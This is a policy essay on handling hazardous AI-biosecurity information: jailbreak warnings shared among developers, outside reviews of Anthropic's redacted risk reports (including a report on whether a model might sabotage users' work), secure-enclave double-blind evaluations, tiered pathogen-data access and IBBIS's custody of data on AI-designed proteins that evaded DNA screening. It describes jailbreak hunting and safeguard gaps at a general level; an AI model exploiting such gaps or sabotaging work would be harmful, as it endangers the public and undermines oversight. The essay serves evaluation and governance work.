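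Companies outside the Forum receive none of the members' confidential warnings. The excluded companies include xAI, which disclosed in the summer of 2025 that its model had advanced biological abilities, Chinese developers, and most companies that build specialised biology models. An attacker needs only one vulnerable model, so a jailbreak that six companies have blocked remains dangerous if a seventh doesn't know about it. Developers of open models particularly need early warnings because they cannot repair copies that users have already downloaded.

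In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to test sharing with non-member companies, beginning with other frontier developers, and it was still working on the expansion in May. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Each new recipient makes a leak more likely, and a thief who obtained a shared collection of jailbreaks could attack several companies' models at once. Sharing with Chinese companies would also raise difficult questions under export rules.

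The Forum could begin with warnings that leave out the most dangerous details. Under its reporting tiers, a company can already tell trusted outsiders that a model can be exploited, without naming the model or describing the method. An outside developer would then know to check its own system for the flaw, though it would still have to find the flaw itself.

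## Outside reviewers who read unredacted company reports

A company that hides hazardous details from the public can still show them to an outside expert and let that expert publish an opinion. Anthropic did this in 2026 with its first Risk Report, which runs to about 100 pages and covers whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. SecureBio, a pandemic-defence non-profit, read the chemical and biological part without redactions, and its Andrew Liu then published *Review of Anthropic's Unredacted Chemical and Biological Risk Report*. *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, a reading list from Homeland Security News Wire, repeats SecureBio's description of the review as the first of its kind.

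SecureBio was well qualified for the job. According to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025 and focused on testing whether a model expands what a person could do with biology, which is harder to measure than what the model knows.

But SecureBio already had a stake in the argument it was reviewing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) names it as one of the advisers on the company's threat models. SecureBio also wrote a multiple-choice virology test that Anthropic used, and it helped develop a set of longer virology tasks. It could probably tell better than anyone if Anthropic had misread the results of those tests, but it was less likely to notice if the tests measured the wrong thing, because it had helped decide what to measure. Few organisations know both AI testing and biological weapons, so adding a second reviewer that had no part in the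 tests may be more realistic than finding a single reviewer with no ties at all.

### What Anthropic removed

The chemical and biological part makes two arguments. The first concerns individuals or small groups who want a known weapon, and Anthropic rates the risk from its models here as "very low but not negligible". The second concerns better-resourced teams trying to create a new weapon, and Anthropic rates this risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty". The first argument contains marked redactions.

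| Subject | What the public can read | What Anthropic marked as redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the models | Scores, comparison groups and some danger thresholds for five kinds of evidence | Nothing |
| Customers exempt from the biological filters | Rough numbers, and the fact that staff vet each case by hand | Parts of the account of vetting, including some of the criteria |
| Search for jailbreaks | The maximum reward, the number of active testers and the use of outside investigators | Some details of both programmes, and some evidence on how far jailbreaks weaken a model |
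| Other safeguards | A general description | One whole subsection and one recent change |
| Routes an attacker might take | Seven of eight | The remaining route, and part of the discussion of stolen models |

Anthropic attributes nearly all these gaps to public safety, which is plausible because a description of how staff vet customers would help someone pose as a legitimate one. But when Anthropic redacted a separate report on whether the same model might sabotage its users' work, it said it was also removing commercially sensitive material whose publication would bring too little public benefit. Readers of the redacted version cannot tell whether a redaction hides a hazard, a trade secret or something embarrassing, so checking the company's reasons for redaction is one of the most useful things a reviewer can do.

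### What a reader of the public version could judge

The public version describes the tests in enough detail for an outsider to find weaknesses in them. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25%, and those who also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Anthropic calculates the uplift as 2.53 times, below the 2.8 threshold it had set for requiring stronger protections, and reports that every plan contained critical failures.

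However, the participants used Claude Opus 4, which is older than the report's main subject, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not repeat the trial because it reserves such expensive tests for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protection. This makes sense for choosing safeguards, since Opus 4.6 already had the stronger set, but it leaves readers with little idea of how much more the newer model would help. On the virology tasks, which are cheaper to run, the newer models scored well above the company's danger threshold.

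The safeguards are much harder to judge from the public version. Anthropic concedes that its most capable models might give significant help to someone with basic technical training, so its "very low" rating depends on filters, vetting and quick repairs, which are the subjects with the most redactions. The company admits that it took longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks it found privately, but does not say how long. Readers can follow the argument for the rating but cannot check several of the facts it depends on.

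Suppose a reader accepts the company's reasoning about the seven visible attack routes and gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, or about 7 in 10,000 in total. If the one hidden route is no worse than the others, the total rises only to about 8 in 10,000. If its chance is 1 in 100, the total rises to about 107 in 10,000, roughly 15 times the reader's estimate. The reader doesn't need to know what the hidden route is, only whether its risk is large enough to change the estimate, and a reviewer could disclose that in a sentence.

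*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do, contains a model for such a sentence. The report assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states near the beginning that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

An outside reviewer can judge only the practices that a company thinks to describe. In August 2026 Anthropic admitted that it had weakly vetted contractors who had access to its models without the biological filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is evidence that a developer can overlook risks from insiders while guarding against outsiders.

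### Describing a test without printing its questions

A company can also leave readers with less to take on trust by describing its tests better. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for this called STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They began with chemical and biological tests and included a three-page template for developers to fill in.

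STREAM asks a developer to explain which threat a test is relevant to, what the questions are like and how people or software graded the answers. The developer should also describe how testers set up the model, give the model's scores with their uncertainty and compare them with human scores. The developer should then explain how the results affected its decision and what result would have led to a different one. It can report almost all of this without publishing a hazardous question.

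Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the fusion center example, tests a model on 80 questions about mistakes in laboratory work. It could report that four virologists wrote the questions and two others checked the answers, that the model scored 62% with its safeguards off, and that human experts scored 40%. It could also report that it had decided in advance to strengthen its filters if the model scored above 50%. It would print one harmless question and keep the other 79 private. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from this report, but a scientist might notice that the experts had only ten minutes for each question, which made the comparison unfair to them.

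By this standard, Anthropic's public account of its uplift trial is good but incomplete. It describes the task, the time limit, the comparison group, the grader and the danger threshold, but its summary omits the number of participants and what training they had. Publishing both would help readers judge how far to trust the result and would be of little use to an attacker.

A reviewer still has to read the hidden questions in a test reported under the STREAM standard, because even a full description of the test cannot prove that they are accurate or realistic. The standard also covers tests of what a model can do, whereas most of the marked redactions in Anthropic's argument about known weapons concern safeguards. A similar standard for safeguards would be harder to write because the details that would convince a reader, such as which attacks still work, are often the ones an attacker wants.

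### How METR disagreed in public

Outside review is of little use if reviewers with private access cannot criticise the company that granted it. METR's review of a different part of the February report is the best evidence that they can do so. In that part, Anthropic argues that there is very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, whether in AI or in fields such as weapons and energy.

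Some of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of its staff, whose estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. METR (2026) concluded that the survey was of little use for judging the overall risk because too few people had answered it, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for a model that could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

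METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A reader who saw only the company's summary would probably have missed this, and one answer can matter in a small survey. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the "very low" rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

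According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied non-public material, and METR also used some from a previous review. Anthropic then prepared changes to its report. METR published one review of the original text and another that accounted for the planned changes, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended the first to readers and promised a further review if the final public version changed its opinion. Without the first review, Anthropic could have corrected the report before anyone outside knew it had been wrong.

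The disagreement was still fairly mild, because METR rejected the argument but accepted the rating. A harder case would arise if a reviewer concluded that a model on sale was too dangerous, since the company would have much more to lose if the review were published.

A reviewer of biological risks would also find it harder to explain an objection publicly. METR could discuss a staff survey freely because the survey wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. If SecureBio thought Anthropic had underestimated the hidden attack route, it could not describe the route in public, and even a vague warning might encourage attackers to look for it. Its best option would be to tell the company first, allow a fixed period for repairs and then publish its overall judgment. That would protect the public only if the company could not extend the period indefinitely.

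### Reviews that come after release

METR published both of its reviews of Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6 after the model's public release. The first, in March, examined the unredacted sabotage report (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more experiments. METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

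This kind of reassurance is much weaker in biology. Anthropic expects an amateur to need weeks or months of help to make a known weapon, so a few weeks without an incident after a release are little evidence that the model is safe. A failed attempt might go unnoticed, and a successful one would be the catastrophe the review was meant to help prevent. A reviewer of biological risks therefore needs to finish before release, or at least soon enough for the company to restrict the model if the review finds serious problems.

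Timing was part of a complaint about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to create a new chemical or biological weapon. In September 2026, outside researchers examined the public evidence and agreed that this was probably right. But they worried that the conclusion relied heavily on the judgment of a few people, since fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main tests and only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

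The researchers also found a possible flaw in an automated test of biological design. Anthropic had published the limits on time and computing resources for the model and the human participants, and the researchers estimated that the humans had between two and ten times more. The model might therefore have done better with more of both. The researchers could make this criticism without seeing the test itself, which is the kind of check STREAM is meant to allow.

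Anthropic had let outside testers assess a nearly finished version of Mythos 5.1 for other risks, including what it might do without human direction, but had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks. The researchers called for an assessor who could see all the non-public data behind the company's decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's review as the example to follow and wanted a similar one for every major release.

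### Who decides whether a review takes place

For now, Anthropic decides how its risk reports are reviewed by outsiders. It has promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full public reviews of them, as the AI commentator Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It can also change its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to the rules on both redaction and review since the February edition. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, can demand an outside review but had not done so by August, according to The Next Web.

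A reviewer that depends on a company's invitation has reason to be tactful, particularly if the company also buys its tests. METR's public criticism suggests that this pressure does not always silence reviewers, but the company could choose a gentler one next time, and readers might not notice. A stronger arrangement would have someone other than the company choose the reviewer, and would require each review to disclose who chose the reviewer, who paid for the review and whether the company could remove any of the text. Government testers can in principle work without the company's invitation, but in the United States they have published much less about what they found.

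The risk of leaks is a weak reason for refusing such reviews. For the sabotage report, Anthropic made the text it had redacted available to its technical employees, an internal team that looks for flaws in its arguments, and some outside reviewers. Two or three more readers under a confidentiality agreement would barely increase the number of people who could leak it. Biological information may need to be shared with fewer people, but a reviewer could read it on site, as foreign experts did with the bird flu papers in 2012.

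### Publishing evidence of suspected misuse

Companies also hold sensitive evidence about what their customers do. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models, including five case studies of biological research it considered potentially dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* calls it the industry's first known admission of this kind.

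Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity in one 30-day period, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The five case studies included work on bird flu and on toxins. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether any intended harm. The count may therefore include legitimate projects, and it may miss projects whose purpose the scientists hid more carefully.

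Anthropic had outside experts read the report before publication, including Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of national biosecurity preparedness under President Obama. Monarez thought the findings supported fears that people were secretly trying to use advanced AI for harm, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, who runs the company's threat intelligence team, was more cautious about one case involving a military institution: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

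Experts who read a finished report can judge whether its claims are plausible and whether any passage would help an attacker. They would also need to read the customers' conversations, including some the company had considered harmless, to judge whether the company had interpreted its customers fairly. That would be closer to what METR did when it used non-public material to check a conclusion, and it would raise privacy problems that a staff survey does not.

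*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that the company withheld the names of the scientists and their institutions because exposure could damage legitimate research. It shared its findings with governments, AI safety organisations and other companies. This division is sensible because a government can investigate a laboratory and another developer can search its own records, while the public can do neither. But a specialist might still recognise a laboratory from its research topic and the date, and a scientist the company wrongly suspected would have no obvious way to respond.

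The Washington Examiner exaggerated the report despite its careful wording. It wrote that scientists had used Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons", although the company had said it did not know their intentions. Such coverage can create an attention hazard even when the report contains no dangerous instructions, because it may lead would-be attackers to think that trained scientists have already found the models useful for weapons.

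Publishing means outsiders can now argue about real cases. Anthropic expects AI companies to see threats in their users' activity that even governments cannot. If the companies kept all that evidence private, biologists could not point out that a suspicious project was routine, and officials deciding how strict the models' filters should be would have to rely on whatever the companies chose to tell them. Those filters already hinder science. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's newer models restrict a wide range of biological questions with both helpful and harmful uses, so researchers have good reason to ask for the evidence behind the restrictions.

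## Testing a model without either side revealing its secrets

METR and SecureBio could judge Anthropic's reports only because the company let them read its secrets. Some tests don't require that trust. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran a trial with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic to find out whether a government could test a company's model without revealing its biology questions to the company or seeing the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

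In an ordinary test, one side has to reveal something secret. If evaluators send questions through a company's usual interface, the company receives them as plain text. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. A government's biology questions may also expose secret intelligence.

Even harmless questions lose their value when they leak, because a company can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models examined. An executive at Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with CAISI, gave a similar reason for keeping questions private in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A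 model's developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but these are among its most valuable assets. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave is isolated computing hardware that runs agreed code while hiding its contents from the machine's operator. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, so an engineer at the cloud company who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

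Encryption alone would not protect the questions, because a program inside the enclave could still copy them and send them to the AI company. The enclave therefore has to prove which program it is running, a step called attestation. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates that layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software at all. The chip signs all the hashes. Each side compares them with the hashes of software it has already inspected, and sends its secrets only if they all match.

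Suppose someone at the AI company adds a line of code that emails the questions to a colleague. The fingerprint changes, the government's computer finds the mismatch, and the questions stay on the government's server. Each side can also make the enclave include a random number in its signed report, so that no one can pass off an old report as a new one.

This still requires some trust in the chip manufacturer, because outsiders cannot inspect the lowest layers of its software. The protection fails if the manufacturer's keys leak or the manufacturer colludes with the cloud company. Researchers have also broken earlier secure chips, in some cases by studying side effects of a computation, such as how long it takes.

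### The 2024 trial, step by step

Anthropic set up a server holding a model, and UK AISI set up one holding a set of biology questions. Each server also held a fake version of the model or questions, with the same format but invented contents. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an NVIDIA H100, a processor widely used for AI.

A researcher wrote the test program using the fake versions and submitted it to both organisations, with rules about what data it could use, when it could run and who would receive the result. Staff at each organisation reviewed the program and rules separately, and either side could refuse. They could also check the enclave's fingerprints through services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that Anthropic could read UK AISI's test program but not the questions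 it would put to the model.

After both sides approved, their servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the test, sent the result only to the researcher who had started it, deleted what remained and shut down.

Beers and Toner say the evaluation took under two hours. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, gives a more precise figure of 28 minutes and 3 seconds for writing, approving and running the test, with everyone on the same call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the result. People spent the other 96% of the time reading and agreeing to things.

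The trial put no secrets at risk because it used a public model and public data. It ran GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on five question-and-answer pairs from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The trial therefore shows that a company and a government institute can agree on a computation and run it together, but not that either would trust the system with something valuable. Five questions are too few to measure a model's biological ability, and the write-up reports timings instead of a score. The researcher could also see the model's internal design, which a company would normally want to hide.

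Beers and Toner concluded that the basic research problems had been solved and that companies could no longer treat privacy and security as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. That conclusion was generous, given that the evidence came from five public questions. Both wrote for CSET, which OpenMined thanks for early funding and support. OpenMined later judged the trial more harshly in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, saying that it gave useful feedback but missed the main milestone of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

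### A test with real secrets

Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 that it had reached that milestone. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini model by two outside evaluators. AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI, used unreleased questions from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. These covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

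| | 2024 trial | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, private |
| Questions | Five public rows | Unreleased sets from MLCommons and Singapore |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Who checked the enclave's signed report | Microsoft and NVIDIA services | Google services |
| Could both sides inspect the code? | Yes | Not all of Google's |
| Who received the output | The researcher who started the test | The evaluators |

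This is much better evidence than the 2024 trial because both sides had something to lose, but it was not a test on a leading model. Google calls Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite "frontier class", but Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates it to 14 months before the announcement, and it belonged to Google's line of small, cheap models. It also ran on a single processor, while the largest models need many working together. The team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about the model.

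Google also had too many roles. Enclaves are meant to protect customers from a dishonest cloud company, but here the cloud company also owned the model, and its services signed and checked the attestation report. AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its questions, because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it. The arrangement was probably safer for AVERI than sending questions through Google's usual interface, but it still depended partly on Google's good faith. A cloud company with no stake in the result would be a better host.

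A result from a sealed test also does not prove that the public will get the same model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes attaching each benchmark score to a fingerprint of the weights tested. A customer could then check, without seeing the weights, that a company was running the model the auditor had examined. For a biological test, the company would also have to show that it had not weakened any separate filters around the model since the test.

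### What people still have to see

AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and assessed them by hand. In a serious biological test, those answers might contain dangerous help. The enclave keeps them from the company, but the evaluator still has to store them securely. UK AISI was still working on the security of its own dangerous-capability tests in October 2026. Export law could also apply if a foreign evaluator read controlled information that an American model had produced.

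Software inside the enclave could grade the answers and release only the total score. That would keep dangerous text away from everyone, but nobody would notice if the software graded a confident but useless answer as a good one.

Sealed tests also work poorly for expert probing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says outside evaluators are valuable partly because they think of new ways to question a model. A virologist who gets a surprising answer will want to change her plan. In the 2024 trial, writing and approving one program took about 27 minutes, so 20 changes at that rate would take about nine hours. The two sides could instead approve a chat program once and let her ask anything, but the company would then be agreeing to questions it could never see, and its usual monitoring would not catch her if she misused the model.

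The same secrecy makes a failure harder to repair. Patricia Paskov of AVERI told NPR that evaluation is part of a cycle in which developers test a model, fix it and test it again. If Larkfield, the invented company from earlier examples, learned only that its model had given dangerous answers to 12 of 80 hidden questions, its engineers would not know which safeguard to change. The evaluator could describe the type of failure without revealing the questions, much as an intelligence analyst writes a tear line, a summary that leaves out the most sensitive details. For a subtle failure, someone at Larkfield would probably have to see at least one of the model's actual answers.

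An enclave also cannot show whether a test measures the right threat. If UK AISI used national security information to write its questions, Larkfield could trust the score completely but still doubt that the questions tested anything important, and it could not check the answer key. To resolve those doubts, the two sides would need a threat model that both could read. Someone would then have to judge what the score means outside the test, which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, told NPR was "very difficult".

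### Analysing pathogen data without taking a copy

Scientists have a similar problem with data that could teach an AI model dangerous biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting such data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name resembles that of the biosafety levels used for laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case for this approach in *Science* the same month.

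| Level | What the data could teach an AI model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use, in a trusted research environment |
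| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Advance screening of users, in a trusted research environment |

The restrictions would apply only to new data, and existing public data would stay open. The proposal relies on evidence that two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of training.

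A trusted research environment is a secure computing system where approved scientists work on sensitive data without taking a copy. Once her project is approved, a scientist sends her program to run on locked-down computers that hold the data, and staff check the results before she can take them away. For the data levels that most concern Bloomfield and colleagues, staff would check for dangerous sequences or instructions as well as private information. If she trained an AI model on the most hazardous data, she could not take its raw weights with her, since they might retain what the model learned from the data.

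Health researchers already work this way, for example when they use OpenSAFELY to analyse medical records in England. These systems have handled large datasets, but not large AI training runs.

The enclave in the 2024 trial hid each side's secrets from the other and from the cloud company, whereas a trusted research environment mainly stops data from leaving, and its operator holds the whole collection. The upper levels would use enclaves too, but Bloomfield and colleagues think that hiding data throughout a research project is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. Scientists often have to look at unusual data to understand it, and they could memorise it or photograph the screen, so the operator still has to vet them.

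### Objections about cost, delay and effect

Trusted research environments are expensive, and these would need secure computers powerful enough to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared platform, with users' fees covering some of the running costs. Without such a platform, small laboratories might not be able to afford to work on the data.

Academics also have little incentive to take part. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia points out that promotion committees reward scientists for releasing code and models openly, and took years to start doing even that. The academic was criticising a separate plan to restrict access to biological AI tools, but a virologist who kept her data secret could lose credit in the same way.

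Delays may do more damage than the expense. The US National Institutes of Health committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have complained that their decisions are arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. They would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. That exception is sensible, but someone would have to invoke it within days, when the same data might also be most useful to an attacker.

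How much protection the levels would provide is also uncertain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers later restored a modest part of the ability that Evo 2's developers had tried to leave out. Keeping data out of one model does little if people can get it elsewhere, and the proposal does not restrict existing data. The proposal would work best if the dangerous abilities depend on detailed new experiments linking a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that they do, but admit that some models already predict how well viruses function from genetic sequences alone. A laboratory in a country without the rules could also publish equivalent data.

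### Who still has to decide

For a fixed test, an enclave removes one reason for choosing a single institution, because a government can keep its questions secret and a company can keep its weights secret without a third organisation holding both. Evaluators in several countries could test the same model without sharing their questions. An enclave would be especially useful for repeating a known test on each new model, since the two sides could reuse most of the approved code.

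Trusted research environments, by contrast, need someone to hold the data, vet the scientists and check what leaves. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create a Pathogen Data Board of experts, separate from the agencies that fund the research, to make the rules. The board would still not be independent of the US government, so foreign scientists might prefer a body such as the Geneva-based IBBIS, which already controls access to one set of sensitive data.

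Neither tool gives anyone the power to require a test. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's projects up to then, the owner of the AI system could refuse any question a researcher proposed. They want a law requiring companies to accept important research they would rather decline. The law would have to specify who chooses the test, who reads the answers and who can act if the model fails.

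## An independent custodian for sensitive data: the Paraphrase Project and IBBIS

In October 2025, IBBIS, the Geneva foundation, became the custodian of sensitive data from a Microsoft-led study that *Science* had just published. IBBIS is to release the data only to approved researchers. The study, known as the Paraphrase Project, found that AI tools for designing proteins could alter known harmful proteins so that the software that checks DNA orders often missed them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, calls DNA manufacturing a "choke point" because a protein designed on a computer is harmless until someone makes it.

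### Telling the people who could fix it

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found the problem in autumn 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They took it to the heads of two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and tests confirmed that both companies' software missed the altered proteins. They also showed a draft paper to a few trusted contacts, some in government. On a Microsoft podcast, Horvitz said that a White House biosecurity official called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. A zero day is a security flaw that defenders don't know about and so have had no time to prepare for.

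Software companies handle such flaws through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds one tells the people who can fix it, keeps quiet while they work and publishes afterwards. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a small group modelled on the emergency teams that respond to computer flaws.

The group first had to decide whom it could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the group reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be worth including. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, said there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". Such people would learn little they could not have worked out themselves. But expertise does not show that a person has good intentions, so the rule probably works best in a small field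 where the experts know one another.

According to Wittmann, all the major screening systems had a correction for the original flaw within a week or two. The group then spent months checking whether the corrections also worked for a wider range of proteins. In about July 2024, it told the rest of the industry through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 members in ten countries. Members learned about the flaw and where to get the updated software at the same time. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the corrections are now used globally.

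The drawback of waiting was that manufacturers outside the group may have used uncorrected software for months without knowing it. An earlier warning would have revealed the flaw to dozens of companies before anyone knew how well the corrections worked. Staying silent was the better choice if nobody else had found the flaw, but the group could not be sure nobody had.

The case was also unusually easy to handle through coordinated disclosure, because the weakness was in software that a few organisations could update. Bakerlee and Alexanian had warned that biological weaknesses are usually much harder to patch than software. Better screening software makes no difference if a manufacturer doesn't screen its orders, and the American guidance on screening is voluntary.

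### Deciding what to publish

The group patched the flaw in two weeks and wrote its first paper within a month. It then spent 18 months to two years working out what it could responsibly publish. Government agencies, international organisations and policy experts gave contradictory advice. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could repeat the work and build on it, while others feared that this would help an attacker. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, who co-wrote the paper, concluded that biologists have no consensus on how to handle hazardous information.

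Diggans, who set up Twist's biosecurity programme and co-wrote the paper, described part of this process, the review of a preliminary version, to the National Academies workshop. The group released that version, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024. Reviewers' opinions varied widely depending on their tolerance for risk, so satisfying all of them gave the most cautious reviewers outsized influence.

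Suppose five reviewers each independently accept 80% of the passages in a draft. If one objection is enough to remove a passage, only about 33% of the draft survives. A majority vote would keep about 94%. The gap would be smaller in practice because real reviewers tend to object to some of the same passages. But a majority vote could also keep a hazardous passage if only one reviewer notices the hazard.

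Evidence could not settle these disagreements because, as Diggans pointed out, nobody could make the proteins in a laboratory to see whether they were excellent weapons. He wanted the field to agree on a vocabulary for information hazards and on formal norms for which ones count as serious. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues later used harmless proteins to study the question in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, but they still describe the true severity of the flaw as unclear.

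The peer reviewers at *Science*, by contrast, asked for some of the sensitive details that the researchers had withheld. As a compromise, the researchers included more information in the published paper than in the preliminary version and offered the rest through controlled access. For each item, they considered whether publishing it would make an attacker's work any easier than public tools already did. Alexanian said that this comparison let them release more. She also found that people in the field thought the study more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology, which often contained little data.

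### What IBBIS holds and who may see it

The authors sorted the withheld material into three tiers.

| Tier | Material | Why the authors restricted it |
|---|---|---|
| First | The altered protein sequences | They could save an attacker some work |
| Second | The same sequences, with a record of which ones the screening software caught | They could save an attacker considerably more |
| Third | The software the team used | It would give an attacker a finished tool |

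An applicant has to tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves it, the applicant signs a usage agreement that is tailored to the request and includes a promise not to disclose the material. The applicant then receives the data.

The procedure borrows from the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their customers. Alexanian said that IBBIS expects most applicants to qualify and tries to identify the few who should not. Applicants should belong to a recognisable institution or have a good explanation of why they don't. IBBIS promises to give rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply if they think it made a mistake.

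IBBIS can release material to everyone once the risk has subsided. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for storage and reviews permanently. Microsoft copied the idea from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which has an endowment meant to last as long as the university.

Deciding when to declassify the sequences could be difficult. They become less dangerous as manufacturers improve their software, but they could still help an attacker who finds one manufacturer using an old version, so IBBIS would need to know which versions manufacturers use. Diggans has suggested repeating the whole study every six months, because the AI tools it used were already two years old when the paper came out. This would give IBBIS some of the evidence it needs, but it would also produce new hazardous data for IBBIS to guard.

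Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many people have applied for access, how many IBBIS has approved or refused, or how long decisions take. The size of the endowment and the names of the committee members do not seem to be public either. The scheme shows that a journal, a company and a foundation can agree on controlled access, but there is no public evidence yet of how well it serves scientists or keeps out people who might misuse the data. IBBIS could publish yearly totals and its most common reasons for refusal without helping an attacker.

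### An application from Accra

Suppose Esi Boateng runs a three-person company in Accra that writes software for checking DNA orders. She wants to know whether her program catches the altered proteins. She tells IBBIS who she is and where she works, sends a plan for the test, and asks for material from the first two tiers. She doesn't ask for the software in the third tier because she doesn't need to make more sequences.

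Boateng's company is a year old and has published nothing, so the committee can't treat it as a recognisable institution. She explains that she left a university post to start it, and her former head of department confirms this. The committee approves her request for the sequences but withholds the record of which ones other programs caught, because her plan doesn't seem to require it.

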